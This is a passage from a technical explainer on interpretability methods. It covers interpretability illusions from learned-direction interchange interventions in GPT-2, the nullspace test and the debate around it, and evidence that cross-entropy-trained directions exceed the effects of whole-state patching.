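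Makelov and colleagues applied the test to two directions at the last token in the Mary and John task, one from the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one from the residual stream after layer 8. The sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the names. The middle column shows the fractional logit difference decrease, which is 100 percent when the two names have equal logits after the intervention.

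| What the swap copies | Logit measure | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 8 MLP** | | |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| **Residual stream** | | |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

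Removing the nullspace part of the learned direction in the MLP eliminates more than two thirds of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect alone. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The rowspace part alone still has an effect of 13.5 percent, so it is not perfectly dormant. If the logit difference responds in proportion to the size of the change, these figures imply that the two name orders differ about six times as much along the nullspace part as along the rowspace part. This is consistent with the activations, which separate the two orders much more clearly in the nullspace.

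Makelov and colleagues also examined what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Without an intervention, its contribution to the direction that steers the name movers' attention depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap, it depends strongly on the order, with the opposite sign. So the swap makes the MLP produce a signal that it barely produces normally.

The problem persists in larger subspaces. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, the search reached 62 percent on the logit measure and 13 percent accuracy. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into its two parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace containing all of them, which reduced the effect to 17 percent. As in the three-neuron network, copying more of the state removed most of the effect, because the swap now gave the dormant directions their natural values. A 100-dimensional subspace in the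 residual stream kept its full effect after the same procedure.

### The direction in the residual stream

The nullspace test takes more judgment in the residual stream, because every direction there connects to some later component. Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of three name mover heads as a stand-in for all the later components. These matrices help determine where the heads attend, and together they read 192 of the 768 dimensions. Those 192 count as the rowspace and the other 576 as the nullspace. The learned direction has 91 percent of its length in the rowspace, compared with about 50 percent for a random direction. Its nullspace part still has a small effect, possibly because other heads read the signal too.

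The more important evidence doesn't come from patching the learned direction. To find out what the name movers read, Makelov and colleagues calculated which change in the residual stream would shift those heads' attention most strongly from one name to the other, then averaged the result over many sentences to get a single direction. They used knowledge of the heads but didn't search for a direction that changed the network's answer. The cosine similarity between this direction and the learned one was 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0.04. Swapping along the calculated direction also worked, with 111.5 percent on the logit measure and 45.1 percent accuracy.

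They then measured how much each attention head and MLP writes along the learned direction. The only heads whose contribution differed between the two name orders were those in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal. The layer 8 MLP did not write along this direction. Searches that used only some of these heads found similar directions, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

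In ordinary web text, the direction tends to be active at words that come just before a repeated name. One passage describes a couple, Rayshawn and Avery, arriving at a building, and ends with "Rayshawn asked Avery". Such examples suggest that the direction has a use outside the researchers' own templates, but Makelov and colleagues chose them from the passages with the most extreme values along the direction and do not report how often the pattern holds.

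Together, these findings are good evidence that the direction is a real part of the mechanism. Known heads write along it, other known heads read it, and natural inputs vary along it. The MLP direction shares only the reading step, since the name movers can read what it writes once an intervention has activated it.

Makelov and colleagues have another reason for recommending a search in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers compute at a token position goes into the stream, so a signal at that position can't bypass the site through a skip connection, as it can bypass an MLP. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they conclude that a direction there can't be causal but dormant. That seems too strong. The real signal must pass through this bottleneck, but a search could still combine it with other directions that hardly vary across these inputs and that later layers would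 respond to. The bottleneck argument also doesn't explain why the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

### One direction for each fact

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts known to the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model give one landmark's city when prompted about the other, and they repeated this across layers. The learned directions very often changed the answer, but their rowspace parts alone had almost no effect, and neither did copying the whole MLP state. The difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part and only about 0.4 with the rowspace part.

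*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Each direction therefore had to support only the trivial hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. The objection is fair because a search can easily succeed on a single pair even in an untrained network. The Mary and John result is stronger because its direction passed a held-out test.

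The experiment is more useful for what it implies about model editing. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to an MLP's output weights:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a c^{\top} .$$

The matrix $ac^{\top}$ has rank one, since everything it adds to the layer's output points along $a$. A swap along $v$ also changes the MLP's output along a single direction, adding $\big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}v$. Setting $a$ equal to this change and choosing $c$ so that $c \cdot h_b = 1$ gives an edit with exactly the same effect on the base state. The edit applies at every token, while the swap applies at only one, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

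Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits by interventions on one direction. In layers 20 to 35 the two were very similar, and the interventions lost nearly all their effect without their nullspace part. This may explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. An edit only needs to create a route to the new answer, so its success isn't evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

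### Whether 4.2 percent is an effect

The reply comes from the group that developed DAS. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticizes. Both sides accept the measurements but disagree about what to call them.

One objection is that the MLP direction has too small an effect. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 4.2 percent, in a network that does the task correctly about 91 percent of the time. The reply counts this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The search it reports in the same place also reached about 4 percent, compared with 70 percent in the residual stream. A researcher who required a high IIA would not have reported the MLP direction, and so could not have been misled by it.

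The reply also argues that the logit measure can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent, although the two names are almost equally probable before and after. That is true, but GPT-2 strongly favors the correct name on this task. Its average logit difference on the test sentences is about 3.3, which makes the correct name about 27 times as probable as the other. A decrease of 46.7 percent lowers that ratio to about 6, so the network still favors the correct name, but much less strongly.

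Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a signal. That is the case here, since four heads write the position signal and mainly three read it. The reply itself contains good evidence that changing one component may be too little to change the answer. In its experiments, IIA was 0 percent for every direction trained on a single head of layer 8, and below 20 percent for a direction trained on both of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified in that layer. If 4.2 percent counts as a failure, each of these two heads on its own would fail too, although both sides agree that they help carry the signal.

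So a low IIA can't rule out that a single component contributes, and the logit measure is better for comparing components. The logit measure also shows more clearly why the MLP direction is a problem. The direction's effect of 46.7 percent would make the MLP look like an important part of the mechanism, but copying the whole MLP moves the logits slightly the other way. Requiring a high IIA would have prevented this mistake, but it wouldn't always work, because the illusory direction in the three-neuron network gives the predicted output on every pair.

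### Running the test on the three-neuron network

The more fundamental objection is that the nullspace test rejects good explanations. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron of the three-neuron network as the obviously correct direction, but the reply finds that only 20 percent of its effect remains under the test. The reply doesn't report the result for the illusory direction, but the network is small enough to calculate both.

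The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the rowspace is the line in that direction and the nullspace is everything perpendicular to it. Projecting the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), onto the line gives (0, 0.4, 0.2). The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with this projection is 0.8. The swap therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the base state. This raises the output by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8, whereas the original swap raised it by 4.

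The projection of the illusory direction is longer, about (0, 0.57, 0.28). By the same calculation, the output rises by 1.6, to 2.6. On this version of the test, the illusory direction does better than the good one.

But the formula for swapping a direction assumes a vector of length 1, and neither projection has that length. The formula multiplies by the vector twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to apply the change, so a vector of length 0.45 produces only 0.45², or 20 percent, of the intended effect. Scaled to length 1, both projections become the same vector, $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Swapping along it gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

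| Direction | Original swap | Rowspace part as projected | Rowspace part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| Halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | 5 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

A footnote in the reply says that Makelov and colleagues' code does scale the two parts to length 1, and that this would make the illusory effect of the good direction even larger because both parts are shorter than 1. But the calculation shows that scaling lengthens the short rowspace part, which restores its effect and completely removes the apparent illusion.

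Scaling the rowspace part to length 1 is also fairer. Suppose a direction is exactly the difference between the source and base states, so that swapping along it copies the whole source state. The nullspace part has no effect here, so the rowspace part alone should have the same effect as the original direction. It does at length 1, but without scaling its effect is smaller because the inputs also differ in the nullspace.

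This corrects the reply's example, but the test still fails in this network because at length 1 the illusory direction passes too, as would any direction that affects the output. The network outputs a single number, so its rowspace is a line and every such direction has the same rowspace part. The test therefore patches along the same vector for each of them and can't distinguish them.

Scaling matters much less in GPT-2. The rowspace part of the MLP direction has length 0.75, so leaving it unscaled would reduce its effect from 13.5 to roughly 8 percent, assuming the effect is proportional to the change. Both effects are far below 46.7 percent. The effect of the rowspace part of the residual-stream direction would fall from 127.5 to about 106 percent, which is still large.

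The broader worry in the reply still holds when the scaling is correct, as the earlier two-neuron network shows. Only the sum of that network's neurons affects its output, so the rowspace is the direction at 45 degrees. The 20-degree direction stores the first input. Removing its nullspace part turns it into the 45-degree direction, which gives the wrong answer for the source (1, 0). The nullspace test would therefore count against a direction that stores exactly the right variable.

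The problem arises only when the source differs from the base in both inputs. When only the first input differs, the rowspace part keeps its full effect. A researcher should therefore run the nullspace test on pairs that differ only in the variable she is looking for, as Makelov and colleagues did with the order of the names.

### What counts as a component

The three-neuron network becomes more like GPT-2 if the first two neurons are hidden activations of an MLP and the third is a signal that bypasses the MLP in the residual stream. The MLP's output weights are then (0, 2), and their rowspace is neuron 2 alone. Removing the nullspace part of the illusory direction leaves neuron 2, which is 0 on every input, so the second patch has no effect and the output stays at 1. Copying the whole MLP has no effect either. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, though less cleanly.

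The test now gives the right result because of the boundary around the MLP. A real MLP's rowspace also has 768 dimensions instead of one, so two directions can have quite different rowspace parts. Some of these parts vary with the inputs while others stay dormant.

Without the boundary, even the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show this themselves by describing the three-neuron network with new axes, all at right angles:

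| Axis | Value on input $x$ | Output weight | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the input |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The network computes the same function, but the illusory direction now carries the input, and the old third neuron is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. The patched states also don't show which description is better. The illusory swap produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 from the nearest state that any input produces, while swapping the third neuron produces (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.8 from its nearest such state.

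The reply uses the same freedom to choose axes to reach a different conclusion. With another choice, the network computes $x - x + x$. Two of its routes cancel, and the illusory swap replaces the value on just one of them, giving $x' - x + x = x'$. On this reading, the swap reveals a second copy of the input. The reply adds that natural inputs will generally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so we should expect learned directions to have a nullspace part. It agrees that such cases will be common in MLPs but regards them as facts about distributed representations.

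In GPT-2, this would mean that the layer 8 MLP contains two position signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out and have no definition of the true explanation to appeal to. Researchers have found whole attention heads that partly cancel one another, so the idea isn't absurd. But Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another. Circuits tend to be sparse, with most MLPs contributing little to a given task. If nearly every MLP between two communicating heads contains such a direction, it would be surprising for all of them to take part.

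They also defend the boundary between components. Tasks that require manipulating names in a text seem to rely mainly on attention heads, while MLPs matter more for recalling facts and common word pairs, so mixing their activations would probably make the account less orderly. This is an assumption about how networks divide their work, but it has the advantage of not depending on the search, since the architecture fixed the boundary before anyone trained a direction.

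Another objection in the reply is that the distribution of activations can't support causal claims, because activations may correlate with a concept without affecting the output. That is a reasonable warning about the plots that compare the two parts' variation, but the main evidence doesn't rest on those plots. The output matrix maps the nullspace part to zero whatever the data, and patching the rowspace part is itself an intervention.

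How much of the disagreement remains depends on what a researcher wants to claim. The MLP direction is real in the sense that GPT-2 has a pathway through which an intervention can change the answer, and someone who wants to steer or edit the network may need nothing more. But the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to track the names' positions is about what happens on natural inputs, when nobody intervenes. The MLP hardly writes the signal under those conditions, which is stronger evidence about that claim than the effect of the learned swap.

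## Comparing the learned effect with the effect of the whole state

In the Mary and John task, swapping the best-supported direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole state at the same site. One would expect copying the whole state to have at least as large an effect, because the state includes everything the direction carries.

Learned directions often have a larger effect than the whole state. On CausalGym, the benchmark by Arora and colleagues, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report a direction for sentiment that scored 109.8 percent on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz ask whether the network or the training method causes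 the extra effect.

### A reference that learns nothing

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the whole input changes these log odds by the total effect, $T$. Copying the whole state at one site changes them by $G$, and swapping a learned part of that state changes them by $e$. The excess is $e - G$.

Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no training, so no search has selected what to copy. It transfers whatever the network computed at the site on the source input. In mediation analysis, which Geiger and colleagues express through interchange interventions, $G$ is the indirect effect of the input through the site.

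We know $G$ before running the experiment when the site is a complete cut, a set of states that everything the two inputs don't share must pass through to reach the output. All the token positions in a layer form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same length and line up token by token. The readout, which is the last layer's state at the last position, is also a complete cut, because the network calculates its logits from it. After a complete cut, the output depends only on the copied states and on things that both runs share, such as the weights. Copying the states from the source run therefore produces the source's output, so $G = T$ exactly for every pair.

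Most studies patch a single position in a layer. This is not a complete cut, because later layers still use the base run's states at the other positions. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the state at either word alone in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. $G$ can also exceed $T$ at an incomplete cut. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, copying the states at both words produced up to 121.7 percent of the total effect. The effect of a learned part at an incomplete cut should therefore be compared with $G$ at that site.

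### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta$ be the source state minus the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds, measured halfway between the two states. To first order, meaning that we treat the network as linear over this range, copying the whole state changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$. Swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it, as in the earlier formula for untrained networks, by

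$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Now take a full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$ at right angles to one another. Their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta .$$

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total, and whenever they do, it will.

A learned direction has to serve many pairs, so we need the average effect. Let $M$ be the average over pairs of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\Delta^{\top} + \Delta w^{\top})$. The mean effect of swapping along $d$ is then

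$$d^{\top} M d ,$$

and the mean effect of copying the whole state is the trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace also equals the sum of $M$'s eigenvalues. The largest value of $d^{\top} M d$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, and the direction that reaches it is the top eigenvector. An objective that always rewards a larger mean effect therefore selects this eigenvector, whether or not it is the direction in which the network stores the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved these results and checked them by computer in the proof language Lean.

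In two dimensions we can follow the calculation by hand. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the output responds equally to both. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| What the swap copies | Movement of the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
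| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Top eigenvector, at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The first coordinate stores the variable, and swapping it gives exactly the effect of the whole state. The top eigenvector has a larger effect because it moves the second coordinate, which the inputs do not change. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second coordinate back, and the network contains no separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

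If we change the gradient to $w = (0, 1)$, the output no longer responds to the coordinate in which the inputs differ, so copying the whole state has an effect of 0. Copying only along the direction at 45 degrees moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. This case is the dormant-pathway illusion, and it differs from the previous one only in the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$.

When all pairs share one output direction, that angle, $\theta$, fixes how far a single direction can exceed the whole state:

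$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2\cos\theta}\,\operatorname{tr} M .$$

The fraction is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. In tasks with only two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout between the output direction and the mean change of the state. The formula then gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state, so a search that rewards larger effects could find one well above that of the whole state. The angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest effect they could find with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent in each model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which limits the size of its logits.

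### How the objective chooses the effect

Tigges and colleagues use the logit difference as their loss, and Mueller and colleagues use cross-entropy. Both losses keep rewarding a larger effect after the output matches the network's own, whereas a squared error is lowest when the output reaches its target and increases if the output overshoots.

Some methods find a direction without using the effect of the intervention. A difference of means, for example, subtracts the average state for one class of inputs from the average for the other. If every pair changes the state along the same line, this direction has, to first order, the same effect as the whole state. The gradient direction at the readout also has the same first-order effect as the whole state. A larger effect requires a mixture of these two directions, and nothing in either method favors such a mixture.

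Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed another objective, called CDAS. They argue that maximizing the probability of a label makes interventions prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the swap used in DAS but trains it to match the network's next-token probabilities on the source input. Write $p$ for the probabilities after the swap, $q$ for those on the source input and $m$ for the average of the two. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

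$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Suppose that there are two possible answers and the network gives the source's answer a probability of 0.70 on the source input. Raising the probability after the swap from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.36 to 0.05, but it raises the CDAS loss from 0 to 0.06.

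### Results at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and other entities, and the Mary and John task. They removed task and model combinations with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168 cases. For each case, they trained single directions at the readout, starting every objective from the same three random directions. Copying the whole state at the readout has an effect of exactly $T$.

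| Objective | Effect on test pairs |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Median of 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at $T$ | Median distance of 3.0 percent from $T$ |
| CDAS | Median of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$, depending on the model |

With cross-entropy, the effect was clearly above $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and the median effect over all cases was 2.34 times $T$. In the earlier comparison of losses, the log odds were −3 on the base and +3 on the source, so an effect of that size would raise them from −3 to about 11. The swap would then make the odds in favor of the source answer about 60,000 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 when the network runs on the source input itself.

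The choice of objective is a convincing explanation for the difference, since the starting directions were the same. Unfinished training is not a convincing explanation, because the cross-entropy directions were much the same after ten passes through the data as after one. The effect of CDAS varied more across individual cases than its medians suggest, from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$, because CDAS matches a whole distribution of next tokens rather than the log odds of two answers.

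Another possible explanation for the whole state's smaller effect is that the state carries a second difference between the inputs. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for instance, the source may replace "minister" with "senators", which changes both the word and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt six tasks so that only the number changed. Cross-entropy still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

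In some tasks no single direction can reach $T$. Suppose one pair changes the state and the output only along the first coordinate, and another pair only along the second. Copying the whole state produces the full effect for both, but copying along any one direction produces at most half the average effect. The same limit applied in the Mary and John task with twenty names, where different pairs contrast different names. But with 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded $T$ on that task in every model, so a larger subspace can reveal an excess over $T$ that a single direction misses.

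The excess, which is a measurable form of overfitting the test, remained on new data. In the two-name version of the Mary and John task, the effects of directions trained on ten templates exceeded $T$ on five others in all 13 cases. For facts about entities, the effect of DAS exceeded $T$ on new prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. Testing on new examples removes the part of an effect that depends on particular training examples, but not a shift that the swap causes in every example.

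The excess over $T$ mostly disappeared in tests further from the training data. On new grammatical constructions, the median effect of cross-entropy DAS was only 0.45 times $T$, and directions trained on one movie-review template reached 0.83 times $T$ on other sentiment templates. This was mostly because no direction could exceed $T$ by much under those conditions. DAS usually still exceeded $T$ in the cases where a direction could.

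### Results inside the network

Inside a network, the effect of the whole state varies from site to site and has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to about 1 billion parameters, at every region of the sentence and every second layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median difference at those sites was 0.14 times $T$.

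Patching one position may underestimate its contribution, because another position may hold the same information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other region in the same layer and subtracted the effect of patching that region alone. They used the training pairs to choose the larger of the single and joint measurements, which they call $G^*$. DAS still had a significantly larger effect than $G^*$ at 15,998 sites.

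At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though $G^*$ was not significantly above zero. Most of these effects were small (median $0.04T$), but one in ten exceeded $0.43T$. A map of learned effects would mark such sites as part of the mechanism, although the network passes almost no information about the change in input through them.

Much of the excess comes from changes in later attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each swap while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58 percent of the total excess over whole-state patching, but only about 10 percent of the total effect of whole-state patching.

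The same geometry explains how this can happen. An attention head gives each word a score, and a higher score means more attention. If $a$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the state at a word, copying the whole state changes the score by about $a \cdot \Delta$, and swapping along $d$ changes it by about $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. When $a$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, copying the whole state leaves the score roughly unchanged, but swapping along a direction between them raises it. A word that receives 1 percent of a head's attention will receive about half once its score rises by 4.6. However, this geometry did not predict where the effect would pass through attention any better than simple measures such as the size of $\Delta$.

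Changing the loss inside the network helps only if the target is right. With a squared error aimed at $T$, the learned effect still exceeded $G$ by a median of 0.09 times $T$, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy, because most single sites carry only part of the total effect. CDAS has the same problem, since its target is the output for the complete source input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed the squared error at each site's own $G$, the learned effect stayed close to $G$. But that agreement is no longer independent evidence, because the search selected the direction to match $G$.

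A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. Outside the Mary and John task, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. The excess depends on which direction the researcher swaps, and an objective that rewards a large effect leads the search to directions like the halfway one.

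### CausalGym's ranking

Arora and colleagues included whole-state patching in their detailed results and described it as "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". Yet DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of the 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods combined did so in 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

The two tasks from the 14-million-parameter model discussed earlier show why the effect of whole-state patching is a useful reference. For "The guard behind the managers", DAS had an effect of 3.47 and whole-state patching 3.28. For "ever" against "never", DAS had an effect of 5.50 but whole-state patching only 0.10. The control task had already cast doubt on this second DAS result, but whole-state patching shows more directly that the network makes almost no use of the difference between "ever" and "never".

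Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the benchmark's released code, which swapped the token positions for the base and the source. This made no difference on ten tasks, including the one with "ever", where the positions coincide. On the other 19, including the one about the guard, the code sometimes patched the wrong word. When they corrected the error and reran five model sizes, the difference of means and the linear probes came very close to whole-state patching on those 19 tasks, while DAS remained 1.9 to 3.7 times as high. The correction therefore improves the simpler methods' results but does not explain DAS's lead.

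Selectivity gives a different ranking from raw effects. DAS was more selective than whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. To test whether DAS finds better places to intervene, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps for six models and measured $G^*$ at DAS's best region in each layer. $G^*$ there was about as large as the best whole-state effect anywhere in that layer. DAS's lead therefore came from larger effects at its chosen regions, not from choosing better ones.

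The evidence better supports the published account of where information travels. One task contrasts "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught any" with "The farmer that contacted no guard has caught some". Arora and colleagues concluded that the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model shows the same path. However, DAS also had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at the word "No" in layers 6 to 8, where $G^*$ was at most 0.06 times $T$. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97 percent of that effect. A researcher who relied only on the learned effects would conclude that the network was still using the first word long after the information had moved to later words.

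### A sentiment direction above 100 percent

Tigges and colleagues trained their sentiment direction on the state at the adjective in short movie reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". On reviews with new adjectives, swapping along this direction produced 109.8 percent of the total effect in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 71.1 percent for a direction from a linear classifier. Both figures are for the best layer.

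Their code applied this swap at every position in the layer. Because this is a complete cut, whole-state patching scores exactly 100 percent, and the published result exceeds it by 9.8 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on seven models with three random starts each. In the original model they got 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85.0 to 137.4 after allowing for the choice of layer. The interval included 100 percent in six models and was entirely below it in the seventh. The 22 to 28 test prompts per model are too few to establish that the direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

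Other results are better evidence for this direction than its score above 100 percent. Tigges and colleagues also tested it on real movie reviews from another dataset, where intervening on it reversed the model's answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for the classifier's direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from DAS and the classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.87, although DAS was trained on the model's output and the classifier only on its states. This agreement supports the view that the sentiment direction is real.

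### Auditing a movie review

For anyone reporting a learned effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure $G^*$ at the same site, with its uncertainty. At a complete cut, use $T$.
2. Report the learned effect divided by $G^*$. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

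In every case, the researcher should also repeat the swap with attention held fixed. At each site, this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

The following audit uses the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The review template is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source uses an adjective and verb of the opposite sentiment. The last row uses a different template, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are multiples of $T$, averaged over the test pairs, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

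| Site | $G^*$ | Learned effect | Learned effect with attention fixed | Ratio of learned effect to $G^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, "sweet" | 0.50 (0.47 to 0.54) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.62 (0.52 to 0.72) |
| Layer 8, "sweet" | 0.54 (0.51 to 0.57) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04) |
| Layer 10, "cherished" | 0.102 (0.093 to 0.110) | 0.86 | 0.09 | 8.5 (7.8 to 9.3) |
| Readout | Exactly 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 (2.91 to 3.05) |
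| Layer 16, "I" before "cherished" | About 0, at most 0.0004 | 0.048 | 0.006 | – |
| Layer 12, "very" | About 0, at most 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |

The learned effects alone would rank "cherished" in layer 10 above "sweet" in layer 8, but the whole-state effects reverse the order. Nearly all of the learned effect at "cherished" disappears when attention is fixed. The network uses that site, but only slightly. At the readout, the learned effect still exceeds the whole-state effect when attention is fixed, because no attention follows the readout. The excess there comes directly from the angle between the output direction and the change in the state.

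The ratio of 0.62 at "sweet" in layer 2 is not evidence against the direction, because a single direction patched alone may capture only part of what the whole state contributes, especially when $G^*$ includes its contribution together with another region. The last two rows would fail the check. In the last row, the learned effect is almost half of $T$, but the whole state at that position has no detectable effect. Fixing attention removes only 12 percent, so an audit that looked only for changes in attention would have missed this failure.

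### When the comparison misleads

The check compares measured effects, so it does not depend on the first-order theory. The theory explains the excess and works well at the readout, where the trace of $M$ was typically within a few percent of $T$. It is less reliable inside the network, where trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. In Gemma-2, which limits the size of its logits, the theory also underestimated the largest effect at the readout in many tasks.

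The reference is also incomplete inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz patch only the last token of each region, and they patch at most two regions together. If the network spreads a variable over three regions, or over the earlier tokens of a phrase, $G^*$ can be too small, and a learned effect may look like an excess even though the network uses the site. Their maps also cover only single directions and mostly small models.

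Many of the tests by Mueller and colleagues require one variable to change while another stays the same, which also puts copying the whole state at a disadvantage. If a learned part does better than the whole state on such a test, that is not an excess in Tanyel and Ayvaz's sense, which applies when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. Even then, an excess may not show up in accuracy. At the readout, cross-entropy DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right in 317 of the cases where the learned effect exceeded $T$.

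Swapping the whole state also gives only a net effect. If the state contained two real signals that pushed the answer in opposite directions, swapping one of them would have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, even without overfitting. Summing the effects of the parts can't distinguish this case from the two-dimensional example, where the opposition came only from how the search divided the state. Opposing signals are an unlikely explanation in the agreement tasks that changed only the number, but a researcher would need to check for them in her own tasks.

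A ratio of 1 also does not show that the direction is the right one. In the earlier network with three hidden neurons, copying the whole state, swapping the third neuron, and swapping the illusory direction each raise the output by 4, so both swaps have a ratio of exactly 1. A search for the largest effect would instead choose a direction that raises the output by 8.3.

In the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, the whole state lacked the learned direction's effect, so the comparison correctly counts against treating the MLP as part of the mechanism. In the residual stream, the learned direction had 1.14 times the effect of the whole state. A researcher should discount the extra 14 percent but has no reason to reject the direction, because the heads that write and read it still provide evidence for it.

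## Checking whether the network reached the answer by its usual route

A learned swap can have an effect of the right size and still work through a route that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, as in the network with three hidden neurons. To check the route, a researcher has to examine the states that the swap creates or what the later layers do with them.

### Why swaps leave the natural states

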